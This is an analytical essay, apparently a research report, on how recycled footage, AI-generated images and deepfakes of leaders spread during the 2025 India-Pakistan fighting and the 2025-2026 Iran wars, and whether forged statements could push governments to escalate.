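India hit the air base at Sargodha on 10 May. A rumour then spread that India had also struck the nearby Kirana Hills, where Pakistan allegedly stores nuclear weapons, and that radiation was leaking. Clary found very little evidence for the rumour beyond false posts about radiation and ambiguous video of a strike in some hills. At least one clip came from a different conflict.

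Around midnight on 12 May, several large Indian nationalist accounts posted almost identical messages about a medical emergency in Pakistan, using hospital photographs from the Covid-19 pandemic. One of them, The Jaipur Dialogues, added a forged government letter confirming the supposed radiation leak. Khan and colleagues took the similar wording and timing as a sign of coordination. The Indian Air Force denied on 12 May that it had hit the Kirana Hills, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said a few days later that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation.

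Few false claims of escalation could be more dangerous than the report that India had bombed Pakistani nuclear warheads in the Kirana Hills. However, it spread mostly after the ceasefire, so it could not have affected the fighting, and Pakistan's government could check its own site. A strike there also cannot explain why Washington became so worried, because Vance telephoned Modi several hours before India attacked the air bases.

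### AI-generated and recycled items

Khan and colleagues at the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH), a Washington think tank, compiled the largest collection of false posts from the conflict. They gathered 1,200 posts from X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, and examined 437 posts on X more closely. Of these, 179 (41%) came from verified accounts and 73 (17%) carried a Community Note.

Recycled footage was the most common kind of false content from both countries. The CSOH team gives no count of AI-generated items, so readers cannot calculate their share of the dataset. The dataset also favours claims that fact-checkers had already noticed, because the team chose its search terms from their reports. The table shows some of the most-viewed items that the team and ISD describe.

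| Item on X | How it was made | Views | Community Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawalpindi's cricket stadium in ruins | AI-generated image | 9.6 million | None |
| Attack on Karachi's port | Footage of a crash in Philadelphia | 2.9 million | Within 40 minutes |
| Pakistani government's promise of a "befitting reply" | Montage with a video-game clip | 2.4 million | After more than 20 hours |
| Pakistani jets shot down over Bhuj, in India | Flight-simulator clip | 2.2 million | Not reported |
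| Karachi's port "in ashes" | Written claim | 2 million | None |
| Chaudhry admits losses | Old footage with an AI voice | 824,800 | None |
| India's strikes of 7 May | Footage of bombing in Gaza | 727,000 | Not reported |

AI-generated content was therefore less common than recycled footage but could reach more people. It could also show a specific general admitting a specific loss, which old footage could not. On the Pakistani side, the longest-running AI campaign used fabricated images and videos of Shivangi Singh, an Indian fighter pilot, in Pakistani custody, although she had not been captured. Footage from video games or earlier wars was good enough for most other purposes.

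### How a post became "confirmed" news

Uzair Rizvi, a fact-checker in Delhi, had examined about 70 false posts by the end of 7 May. He told the Reuters Institute that most false claims began on X and then moved to television, Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Television matters most for exposure because almost half of online Indians get news from it. The survey behind that figure underrepresents older and rural people.

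Jency Jacob, the managing editor of BOOM, said channels broadcast unchecked claims because the government was releasing little information while huge audiences demanded news, and because anchors now read claims directly on their phones, whereas news-desk editors once vetted stories first. Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026), drawing on the *Washington Post* investigation, adds that channels brought in retired officers who made the stories sound credible, and passed on unverified "leaks" from government-linked WhatsApp groups.

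The channels then posted their reports on X, where they seemed to confirm the original rumour. An Indian who doubted the Karachi story on 9 May could have found ten news channels, a government minister, footage of a fire and the port's own account all in agreement. Most of these sources were repeating one another, though they looked separate. Some people asked Grok, X's chatbot, which often gave false or outdated answers, according to Rizvi.

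Some of those who spread the stories did not care whether they were true. The Jaipur Dialogues told its followers, "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it," and advised them to suppress anything that harmed India. Article 14's *In India-Pakistan conflict, the right wing owns, justifies* quotes a post that called anyone who complained of fake news a paid Pakistani agent. Pakistani accounts also spread made-up stories, including one about a drone strike on a military post in the Indian city of Jalandhar. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) lists it among the claims that fact-checkers later disproved.

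India's quick release of evidence may have delayed false claims by Indians. In 2019, India had claimed, without convincing evidence, to have killed hundreds of militants. In 2025, it showed pictures of the damage within hours of its first strikes. Jacob thought this satisfied Indian audiences, who felt no need to invent victories that day, while Pakistani accounts were already posting fake videos. Indian falsehoods surged on 8 May, when the fighting had become harder to follow.

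### Official corrections, blocked accounts and labels

The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, said during the conflict that it had countered at least seven major pieces of misinformation. A network of women journalists complained that several news organisations had ignored such official corrections. But Kalpana Sharma of the independent news site Newslaundry asked why officials had failed to restrain the government-aligned channels. A minister had also helped spread the Karachi story. This raises the suspicion that officials corrected claims that frightened or embarrassed Indians while tolerating flattering ones.

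That is plausible, but proving it would require comparing every claim the bureau checked with every claim it ignored. There are also exceptions. The air force's denial about the Kirana Hills contradicted a rumour that made India look powerful. Police in the Indian district of Poonch promptly rejected major channels' reports that a man killed there was a Pakistani terrorist. He was a local teacher who had died in cross-border shelling. Officials seem to have corrected flattering claims when leaving them alone might have caused trouble with nuclear-armed Pakistan or with residents of a town under fire.

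The Indian government's treatment of its aircraft losses is clearer evidence of selectivity. Indian authorities blocked The Wire, an independent news site, for about 24 hours, until it agreed to remove an article reporting Pakistan's claim to have shot down a French-made fighter. India did not confirm any aircraft losses until weeks after the ceasefire. Pakistani accounts illustrated the losses with photographs of older crashes, and one of these posts received a Community Note within ten minutes. The note was right about the photograph, but readers could easily have concluded from it that the loss was fake too.

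India also ordered X to block local access to about 8,000 accounts, many belonging to influential Pakistanis and Kashmiris. It had already blocked about a dozen Pakistani YouTube channels, including *Dawn*'s. The blocks may have kept some Pakistani falsehoods out of India, but they also shut out people who could have told Indians that Karachi was not burning. Pakistan, by contrast, lifted its long-standing ban on X. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, note that the state then praised Pakistani internet users for countering Indian propaganda.

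Deepfakes aimed at India continued after the fighting. After an Indian pilot died in a crash at the Dubai Air Show in November 2025, a fake video showed the head of the air force criticising the government for buying the aircraft, as BOOM's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era* recounts. In February 2026, India amended its rules to require online platforms to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. Large platforms must also ask users to declare such material when they upload it. The amendment also cut the deadline for obeying an official removal order from 36 hours to three.

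These rules would cover the Chaudhry deepfake and the image of the ruined stadium, but they would not require a label on genuine footage of Philadelphia or Gaza, or on a written claim that Karachi's port was in ashes. Faster removal could limit the spread of a dangerous fake during a short conflict, but a government could use the same power to remove an accurate report of its losses.

### Whether false reports brought war closer

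Several analysts think that misinformation brought India and Pakistan closer to war, or could have. Joyojeet Pal, an expert on social media and politics at the University of Michigan, said it "had the power" to do so (Hindi, 2025, *Misinformation campaign brought India and Pakistan closer to war*). *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink* (Khan, 2025) calls the propaganda strategic rather than accidental. CSOH's director, Raqib Hameed Naik, said in ABC News' *Misinformation war rages online amid India-Pakistan tensions* that people had invented military successes to feed a nationalist appetite for war.

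These statements describe what false content might do and what some of its creators wanted. Whether it affected the conflict depends on the two governments' decisions, most of which have simpler explanations. India decided to strike after a real massacre, before the worst of the false reports. In the Delhi survey, public support for military action had already jumped by then. Pakistan retaliated for missile strikes on its territory, and India attacked air defences in response to drone attacks. The Indian officer in charge of air operations said the "relentless" drone attacks had led India to strike the air bases on 10 May.

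The best evidence that a falsehood increased the pressure to escalate comes from the Pakistani military's public denial that it had sent drones into India on the night of 7 May. Because of that denial, Pakistanis saw India's retaliation the next morning as a second unprovoked attack. Clary reports that some members of Pakistan's elite complained privately that day that their government should have hit back the night before, which, by India's account, it had. By hiding its retaliation, Pakistan's military had created an inaction cost for itself, which it could reduce only by admitting to the drones or attacking again more visibly.

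Pakistan's operation of 10 May was highly visible, and Chaudhry had said that any real Pakistani response would be "visible, loud, and undeniable", but this does not prove that the denial caused the operation. Pakistan's leaders also wanted to deter future attacks, and the foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said that the strike on Nur Khan had left them "no option but to retaliate". If Indian officials are right about the timing, however, Pakistan had begun firing missiles more than an hour before India hit Nur Khan.

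Chaudhry also made a false claim of escalation. At about 1:45 am in Pakistan on 10 May, he said that India had fired six missiles that landed in its own state of Punjab, five of them on Amritsar. Clary found no evidence for this. He suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile attack, or may have misread signs that an Indian attack was coming. According to India's timeline, Pakistani missiles arrived about half an hour before Chaudhry spoke. If so, his claim could have helped justify the decision to fire them but could not have caused it by swaying public opinion.

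Pressure from Indian television is harder to rule out. Channels had spent 9 May celebrating false reports that Pakistani cities had fallen, and India launched its largest attack that night. But India chose military targets and attacked only from a distance. The anchors had wanted it to send troops across the border and attack Karachi's port, and it did neither. If the broadcasts led the public to demand these steps, India's leaders did not take them.

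### Online discussion in 2019 and 2025

If the newer kinds of false content had transformed public reactions, people might have discussed the 2025 conflict very differently from the 2019 crisis. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (Khare, Shin and Singhal, 2026) analysed 305,217 comments from ten communities on the discussion site Reddit. The study used GPT-5.2 to label each comment with a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and one of six frames, such as military security or humanitarian harm. Each crisis then has a profile of 18 numbers, which are the shares of comments with each combination of frame and sentiment.

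They compared these profiles by cosine distance. For two crises with profiles p and q, this is

1 − (p · q) ÷ (|p| |q|)

The distance between two mixes is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The kind of crisis mattered far more than the year. The distance between the Pulwama attack of 2019 and the fighting of May 2025 was only 0.0074, while the distance between Pulwama and a political crisis six months later, when India revoked Kashmir's special constitutional status, was 0.2058.

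The measure is too coarse to show that false content had no effect. A comment celebrating a real air strike and one celebrating an imaginary attack on Karachi could receive the same labels. Khare and colleagues also did not measure whether commenters believed false reports or wanted war, and most of the comments were in English. Moderators or users had removed the text of comments about twice as often in 2025 as in 2019, so some of the angriest comments may be missing.

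The daily figures suggest that the Pahalgam attack worsened the mood more than the fighting did. The share of negative comments rose from about 61% to 75% around the time of the attack. It fell from 68% to 63% around the start of India's strikes, then returned to 67%. Some commenters may have felt relief or pride that India had acted.

### How the governments sold the ceasefire

*Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), by the British research organisation BASIC, attributes the ceasefire to what it calls mutual confidence. Each government trusted the other not to force it to choose between a humiliating defeat and nuclear escalation, and both feared nuclear war. This fits the way the conflict ended. American diplomats carried messages, and two officers agreed the ceasefire by telephone, in a call India took despite false reports of victory on television.

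Both governments then told their publics that they had won, and a year later *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) still compared two competing narratives of the crisis. India released satellite images of nine of the bases and other sites it said it had hit on 10 May. It denied that Trump's trade offers had influenced it and rejected Rubio's statement that it had agreed to broad talks at a neutral site. Pakistan emphasised the Indian aircraft it had shot down and claimed major damage to Indian bases, for which Clary found almost no visual evidence. In the polls taken after the ceasefire, nearly all Pakistanis thought their army had won and Indians' trust in their forces held steady, which suggests that these accounts were popular.

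Some forgeries also gave Indians a reason to see the ceasefire as a victory. One AI-generated image showed Modi directing Munir to sign the agreement, and a fake video had Trump attributing his support for a ceasefire to India's military success. A later deepfake could have undermined the ceasefire by showing Trump saying that India had broken it with a drone attack on Pakistani civilians. The video had more than 344,000 views on Facebook when Full Fact published *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025), but the ceasefire survived.

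Indian nationalists who had followed false television reports of burning ports and captured cities wanted to know why their government had stopped fighting when it seemed to be winning. On 11 May, Vikram Misri, the foreign secretary who had announced the ceasefire, locked his X account after many users abused him and his family. This looks like the penalty that false reports of victory could impose on a leader who stops fighting, but nobody has established how many of the abusers had believed the reports. Most of them also blamed Misri, a civil servant, for a decision that Modi had made.

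## Forged statements attributed to leaders

The deepfake of Pakistan's military spokesman in May 2025 showed him admitting losses, which did not commit Pakistan to any action. A forged threat or order could put more pressure on a leader, because people who believed it would expect the leader to carry it out. Since 2016, forgers have invented a nuclear threat by an Israeli minister, a surrender by Ukraine's president, a mobilisation by Russia's president and an order by the Philippine president to retaliate against China. None of these forgeries committed the person it impersonated to act, but the Israeli one led Pakistan to remind Israel publicly that it also had nuclear weapons.

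### Why a denial should be enough

Voters can punish a leader for breaking a promise only if they think the leader made it. The survey experiments on empty threats did not need to test this because they told respondents what the president had said. A leader can deny making a forged promise, and people who believe the denial have no reason to punish the leader for not keeping it.

For this to work, the denial has to come before anyone acts on the forgery, and it has to reach and convince the people who heard the false words. It must also not cost the leader more support than it saves. Suppose that b is the share of the public that believes the forgery at first, d is the share that still believes it after a denial, and C is the approval the leader would lose by breaking the promise if everyone thought it was real. A leader who says nothing and does nothing loses bC. A leader who denies the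 promise and does nothing loses dC + R, where R is the approval lost because the denial disappoints people who liked the promise. Denying is the better choice as long as

R < (b − d)C

Trager and Vavreck measured an audience cost of 24 points for a specific threat. At that rate, a leader who stays silent about a forgery that fools half the public would lose 12 points. If a denial leaves only a tenth of the public fooled, the leader would lose 2.4 points plus R, the points lost for issuing the denial. The leader should therefore deny the forgery unless R is more than 9.6 points. R is probably smaller than that in most crises, because people who want a strike will resent inaction whether or not the leader comments on a video.

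A forged threat of force can create an audience cost, but a forged surrender can create little or none. To people who believe the surrender, continued fighting looks like their president promising peace and then choosing war. Respondents in Levy and colleagues' study punished that kind of reversal lightly, and a later sample did not punish it at all. A forged surrender is dangerous mainly because soldiers might obey it.

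### An invented Israeli threat and a real Pakistani reply

On 20 December 2016, the obscure website AWDnews published a story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan "with a nuclear attack" if it sent ground troops to Syria. The story was plain text and carelessly written. According to Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016), the headline attributed the threat to the serving minister, but the first paragraph attributed it to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the post in May.

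Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter on 23 December. "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too," he wrote, and hundreds of people retweeted him. Israel's defence ministry tweeted the next day, four days after the report appeared, that it was entirely false.

AWDnews had a small audience, which Reuters' *How Iran spreads disinformation around the world* put at about 12,000 visitors a month two years later. Reuters traced the site to an influence operation based in Iran but could not establish whether the Iranian government was behind it. The small audience did not matter once the story reached the defence minister. The Express Tribune's *Defence minister falls for dumb internet hoax* (2016) suggests that Asif was too offended to check the story, because the threat seemed to come from a country that Pakistan refuses to recognise.

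The exchange ended quickly. The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat* quotes a senior foreign ministry official who complained that Asif did not appear to have consulted anyone. People on social media mocked him. He then tweeted that Pakistan wanted "to coexist in peace", NDTV reported, and he eventually deleted the original tweet. He told Reuters in 2018 that it had been "a learning experience".

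Israel could disown the forged words without discussing its own nuclear arsenal, which it never discusses, so the hoax did not bind it. But the hoax led a Pakistani minister to make a real public statement about nuclear weapons, and he could not later call that statement a forgery. He could drop it easily because it was only a reminder. He had not said what Pakistan would do, and no Pakistani troops were on their way to Syria. The mockery also shows that Pakistanis were not demanding he stand by it.

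In a crisis with India, many of Asif's supporters might have welcomed such a tweet, and softening it two days later could have looked like a retreat. Meyer similarly warns in *Fake News, Real Consequences* that a repeat during a nuclear standoff could be disastrous. Asif was defence minister again in May 2025, but he played down the nuclear danger then.

Only Israel could deny making the fabricated threat, and because it has no diplomatic relations with Pakistan, its defence ministry had to correct Asif in public.

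### A forged surrender and a forged mobilisation

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers placed a deepfake of Zelenskyy on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. The video lasted about a minute, according to Michigan Public (2022), and the fake Zelenskyy told soldiers to lay down their arms. The hackers also put this message on the channel's news ticker. MediaWell reports that the fake Zelenskyy also claimed to have already left Kyiv.

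Ukraine 24 announced that the video was fake, and Zelenskyy replied the same day with a real one. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) translates the real video's caption as "We are at home and defending Ukraine", which contradicted both the fake surrender and the claim that he had fled. Earlier that month, Ukraine's military intelligence agency had released a video warning people to expect such deepfakes.

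The forgery was also crude. The head moved while the body stayed almost still, and Ukrainians ridiculed it. John Scott-Railton, a disinformation researcher at the Citizen Lab, told Fortune (2022) that it failed because it was unconvincing and because Zelenskyy could reply quickly. Because both factors were present, the case does not show whether a quick denial would have been enough against a convincing forgery.

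Nobody has counted how many Ukrainians believed the fake video. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) found that pro-Kremlin Telegram channels admitted it was fake but boasted that it had still made some Ukrainian troops surrender. The channels had reason to exaggerate, and the Ukrainian army kept fighting.

A few days later, the Ukrainian activist Serhii Sternenko shared a deepfake of Putin announcing Russia's surrender. Snopes' *Putin Deepfake Imagines Russian President Announcing Surrender* reports that its maker had altered Putin's mouth in a genuine Kremlin video from 21 February, and that Sternenko soon admitted it was fake. He was showing off how well it was made, and the clip did not commit Putin to anything.

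A more serious forgery of Putin followed on 5 June 2023, when hackers broadcast a false address on radio and television stations in Russian regions near Ukraine. The fake Putin announced that Ukrainian troops had invaded, declared martial law in the Belgorod, Bryansk and Kursk regions, ordered a general mobilisation and told people to evacuate. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said the same day that it was a hack and Putin had given no such address.

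The fake mobilisation address was more believable than a fake surrender would have been, because pro-Ukrainian fighters had been raiding the Belgorod region in the previous two weeks and Putin had ordered a partial mobilisation the year before. People also heard it on their usual stations, where a president would announce a war measure. It is unknown how many believed it, but no mobilisation followed.

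Even listeners who believed the address had little reason to punish Putin for not carrying out the mobilisation, since most people who expect to be called up are relieved to learn that they won't be. The claim of an invasion, however, could have created pressure, because Russians who believed it would have expected a response whatever they thought about the mobilisation. Refuting that claim required showing that Russia still held the border regions, which a spokesman's word alone could not do.

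The Zelenskyy deepfake may have damaged trust in genuine recordings more than it damaged Ukrainian resistance. The Kyiv Independent's *Deepfakes being used to undermine trust during Russian invasion* describes a study of more than 4,800 Twitter posts about deepfakes from the first seven months of 2022. Most of the posts about deepfakes in the war expressed what the researchers considered unhealthy scepticism, including doubts about real footage. Byman and colleagues note that soldiers who learn to distrust messages from their leaders may ignore a legitimate order. In a nuclear crisis, they might ignore an order to stop firing.

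### A forged order to retaliate against China

The clearest forged threat in these cases came from the Philippines in April 2024. The YouTube channel Dapat Balita posted a slideshow of Chinese ships in the South China Sea, accompanied by an AI-generated imitation of President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s voice. The fake Marcos said he had told soldiers to "retaliate against China if necessary". He also described a supposed "gentlemen's agreement" between his predecessor, Rodrigo Duterte, and China's president, Xi Jinping, as treason.

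Both forged statements exaggerated things Marcos had said. Zagrusvon (2025), in *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat*, recalls that in late March he had promised "proportionate, deliberate, and reasonable" countermeasures to Chinese attacks at sea. He had also said he was horrified by the idea of a secret agreement that compromised Philippine rights. The forger turned a vague warning into an instruction to the armed forces. In Trager and Vavreck's experiment, this kind of change raised the penalty for backing down.

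The presidential communications office denied the recording on Facebook at 8:31 pm on 23 April. "No such directive exists nor has been made," it said. The original video had disappeared by the time Zagrusvon tried to date it, so she estimated from outside data on the channel's views that it had been online for 72 to 97 hours when the denial came.

The true delay may have been shorter. Zagrusvon dates the clip by a jump in the channel's views on 19 and 20 April, but the channel's list of recent videos dates the two titles closest to the forgery, both about Marcos and retaliation against China, to the following day. If the clip was one of those, the office took two to three days to respond, which is still far slower than Zelenskyy.

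The clip's reach is also uncertain. The same data show about 1.24 million views on the day Zagrusvon identifies, but they cover the whole channel, and third-party estimates can be wrong. The major Philippine news outlets reported the clip only after the government had denied it, so most of their audiences would have heard about the forgery and the denial together. Copies kept circulating, however. The Philippine fact-checking organisation VERA Files corrected a version on 10 May, more than two weeks later, in *Audio clip of Marcos calling Duterte's 'gentlemen's agreement' with China treason FAKE* (2024).

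The Philippines has no nuclear weapons, but a 1951 treaty commits the United States to act against the common danger if anyone attacks Philippine forces. A clash with China could therefore involve two nuclear powers. On 22 April, the day before the denial, about 11,000 American and 5,000 Philippine troops began their annual Balikatan exercise, according to the South China Morning Post's *'Audio deepfake' of Marcos Jnr ordering military action against China*. A communications official told reporters that earlier deepfakes had playfully shown Marcos singing and dancing, but that this one was serious because it affected foreign policy.

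The exercise raised the stakes but also made the forgery easier to check. American officers who heard that their ally was about to attack Chinese ships could have asked the Philippine officers they were working with. The treaty covers attacks on the Philippines, so Washington would have had a reason to hold back if the Philippines had attacked without provocation. There is no sign that any Philippine commander treated the recording as an order, or that China responded militarily.

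It was also a poor way to bind Marcos, so R in the earlier formula was close to zero. Because the voice had said "if necessary", listeners who were fooled could accuse him of breaking his word only after a clash in which he failed to retaliate. His office could also deny the order without withdrawing his real promise of countermeasures, so he did not have to sound softer on China.

The Philippine government said publicly that it suspected a foreign actor, according to the South China Morning Post's *Philippines says 'foreign actor' behind Marcos Jnr deepfake urging military action*. A senior member of the House of Representatives thought the forger was probably in the southern Philippines. Police found that the managers of a Facebook page with the channel's name were based in the Philippines and Pakistan, but this does little to identify the forger. Ramon Beleno, a political scientist in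 Davao City, doubted that China or its supporters were responsible because he thought they had no interest in raising tensions. The forger could also have wanted advertising money and had no political motive.

### Ukrainian lawmakers in 2026

By 2026 forgers could produce much better videos than the one of Zelenskyy, and some chose less prominent targets. In August, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian members of parliament appearing to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026).

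That is a modest audience. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake Ukrainians* reports that an AI-generated video telling Ukrainians that their soldiers were dying so that politicians could buy villas reached 900,000 views in May. View counts also do not show how many viewers were Ukrainian or how many believed the lawmakers had really spoken.

The forged statements could make Ukraine's politicians look divided about the war, but they could not have committed the country to surrender even if everyone had believed them, because two lawmakers cannot surrender on its behalf. Division was plausible that summer. Zelenskyy had dismissed his popular defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, which led to street protests, and Fedorov later called for wartime elections. In *Russian disinformation tests its Ukraine election playbook* (Fornusek, 2026), the political scientist Alyona Hurkivska says that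 Russian disinformation aims less to convince people of a particular claim than to undermine trust in politicians and institutions.

A forgery is harder to dismiss when it draws on a real division. In March 2022, the Ukrainian public knew that Zelenskyy would not surrender, but it might be less sure what a little-known member of parliament thinks about negotiations. Forgers had already exploited the rivalry between Zelenskyy and Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi. DFRLab found that in November 2023 pro-Kremlin sources made three videos in which Zaluzhnyi seemed to blame Zelenskyy for the death of an aide and to fear for his own life.

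Some recent videos are harder to rebut because they show people nobody can identify. Euronews (2026) describes face-swapped videos of Ukrainian soldiers who complain that their commanders have abandoned them and present leaving their posts as the only way out. Zelenskyy could go on camera to say that he had not surrendered, but an invented soldier has no real counterpart who can do the same, so the army can only reply that it has no record of him.

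### When forged words could bind a leader

Leaders are most vulnerable to forged statements when they cannot speak publicly. Byman and colleagues describe a stilted address by Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, that some critics took for a deepfake. The video may have been genuine and the president ill, but uncertainty about his condition persisted, and soldiers attempted a coup. A president who is in a bunker or on a long flight, or whose communications the enemy has damaged, could be unable to respond publicly for several hours. Marcos faced no such obstacle, yet his office took two to four days to respond, and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 lasted only four days in total.

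Silence also does harm when a leader could deny a forgery but has a reason not to. Governments rarely discuss where their nuclear weapons are. According to Meyer, official secrecy kept the United States from confirming or denying a false report in August 2016 that it had moved its nuclear bombs from Turkey to Romania. A leader can easily deny having ordered warheads out of storage if only the order is in question, but denial is harder if the forgery includes true details about the storage site, because a full rebuttal would confirm them.

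A denial can look like weakness when the forged threat is popular and the leader has no tough policy of their own to repeat. If a prime minister who has said nothing since a massacre denies having promised to strike within a day, supporters may conclude that there will be no strike. The formula then favors silence instead. With R at 12 points, the leader in the earlier example would lose 14.4 points by denying the promise and 12 by staying silent. The leader would still be under pressure after staying silent, because half the public is waiting for the strike.

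The prime minister could avoid much of this loss by denying the deadline but promising to respond at a time of India's or Pakistan's choosing. Modi's supporters accepted that kind of promise in the 2022 survey. The forger would still have pushed a leader who wanted to make no promise into making a vague one.

People are least likely to accept a denial when the forgery confirms what they already want or believe. In the experiments, trust in video made false denials less effective, and it could do the same to a true one. Supporters may decide that the leader said the words in private and is now denying them for diplomatic reasons. That belief is hard to disprove, because leaders sometimes behave that way.

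Foreign governments can also reject a denial. In 2017 hackers planted false quotations from Qatar's emir. Qatar disowned the quotations, but several Gulf states began a confrontation with it anyway. They had older grievances against Qatar, so the quotations may have been more a pretext than a cause, but the denial did not stop them because they did not want to accept it.

A leader may also adopt the forged words. If a forged promise to retaliate proves popular, a prime minister facing an election could repeat it. The commitment would then be real, and the rival would have heard it from the prime minister directly. Breaking it would carry the ordinary audience cost, even if the original video were proved fake.

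Nothing like this has happened in the known cases. Asif came closest, because he made a real statement in reply to invented words. But he had time to withdraw it, and nobody was fighting. In February 2019, with aircraft in the air, India refused to put Khan through to Modi. A forged ultimatum from either man that night would have reached the other country's public at once, while an official denial to the other government would have had to go through a high commissioner.

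## AI-generated video in the 2025 and 2026 wars with Iran

During the two wars with Iran, people posted thousands of fake scenes of war, rather than a forged statement by one person. They could do this because by 2025 anyone could make a realistic video of an air strike by typing a description of it. If a large volume of synthetic media can push nuclear-armed governments towards escalation, these wars are a likely place to find evidence of it.

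Israel began the first war on 13 June 2025 by attacking Iranian nuclear and military sites. Iran replied with missiles, the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities on 22 June, and a ceasefire took effect two days later. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired on Israel, American bases and several Gulf states, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum to end the war on 17 June, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. Fighting over the strait continued into December, when CBS News ran a live report headlined *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

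### The most viewed fakes

BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found in *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* that the three most viewed fakes of the 2025 war had more than 100 million views between them. Sea and Job's *Israel-Iran conflict triggers surge in AI-driven disinformation* repeats the team's figures for individual posts. In March 2026, BBC Verify estimated that AI-generated videos and satellite images of the new war had hundreds of millions of views.

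VERA Files' *Aerial footage of airstrikes in Iran AI-generated* reports 17.6 million views for one video that two Facebook users and a Facebook page shared with Filipinos, far from the fighting. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Old and AI-generated content circulates amid Middle East conflict* describes an image with a caption announcing an Iranian missile launch that no one had yet confirmed.

| Item | War | How it was made | Reach | Reported by |
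|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles falling on Tel Aviv | 2025 | AI-generated image | 27 million views | Sea and Job |
| An F-35 fighter | 2025 | Flight-simulator clip | 21 million views | Sea and Job |
| Air strikes on Iran, seen from above | 2025 | AI-generated video | 17.6 million views | VERA Files |
| "Iran has launched missiles at Israel" | 2025 | Image of unreported origin | 4.5 million views | Eurovision News Spotlight |
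| Dubai's Burj Khalifa tower in flames | 2026 | AI-generated video | Tens of millions of views | BBC Verify |
| Missiles striking Tel Aviv | 2026 | AI-generated video | More than 300 posts | BBC Verify |

The announcement of a missile launch was, strictly speaking, a false claim of escalation, but Israel had already attacked and Iran soon fired missiles. The announcement could have misled people for a few hours about when Iran retaliated, but not about whether it would.

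Other fakes in 2026 showed American soldiers in Iranian captivity and American embassies on fire, according to Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026). In 2019, Pakistan's capture of a real Indian pilot led India to threaten missile strikes. Fake prisoners are less likely to lead a government to make such threats, because its army can check whether any soldiers are missing, which the public can't do.

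### How much of the false content was synthetic

The best count, from the 2025 war, is in the Israel Internet Association's *Ballistic Fakes*, which examined 592 fact-checks by 50 organisations. According to The Jerusalem Post, about a fifth of the false content was AI-generated, and more than 70% was real material taken out of context. One video that supposedly showed an Iranian attack on oil refineries in Haifa came from a Chinese firefighting drill in 2015.

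Of the false items, 44% showed damage to buildings and infrastructure and 39% showed explosions, fire or smoke. These included a false claim of an explosion at Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that the United States did bomb on 22 June. The newspaper's summary did not list radiation leaks among the main categories. Only 2% of the items impersonated an official body, so forged statements were rare.

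EDMO (2025) nevertheless described AI-generated content as leading the false news for the first time. Both findings could be right if a few AI-generated clips got a large share of the views while recycled footage made up most of the items.

The 2026 war produced more false content, though it is unclear whether a larger share of it was synthetic. In June 2025, 212 of the 1,502 fact-checks by EDMO's members (14%) concerned the war with Iran. In March 2026, 665 of 1,690 did (39%), according to EDMO (2026). The daily rate grew much less, from about 18 fact-checks per day of fighting in the first war, which lasted only 12 days, to 21 per day in March 2026.

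Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* tried to measure the AI share from Community Notes on X. Notes that mentioned AI rose from 1.5% of all notes at the time of the 2024 American election to 7–8% in early 2026, and more than 5,000 of them have appeared since the war began. The measure is rough because it covers every subject on X, and some notes may have wrongly labelled real footage as AI-generated. The search terms also included "bot" and "bots", so the count could include complaints about automated accounts that had posted no AI-generated media.

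Counts of the fakes vary widely. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral* cites a *New York Times* investigation that identified more than 110 unique AI fakes in the first two weeks. *The AI Propaganda War* (2026), by Cyabra, a company that tracks fake accounts, counted more than 37,000 AI-generated or manipulated items in the first week alone, with 145 million views. The larger number presumably includes many copies and variations. Those items averaged about 3,900 views each, so most of the campaign's output reached very few people.

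### Who made them

*Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026), by FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, attributes most of the AI-generated videos to networks linked to the Iranian government. X's head of product said that 99% of the accounts posting such videos on X were trying to earn money from its payments to popular users. These claims are hard to reconcile, and neither source resolves the discrepancy. Tuquero (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that many of the accounts had no known link to Iran. An FDD analyst told her that some in India and Pakistan seemed to be commercial.

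Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher, estimated for BBC Verify that X pays $8–12 per million views by verified users. A clip with 10 million views would earn at most $120, even if every viewer were verified. At that rate, posting fakes is profitable only for someone who can produce them almost automatically, which may be why so many were near-copies.

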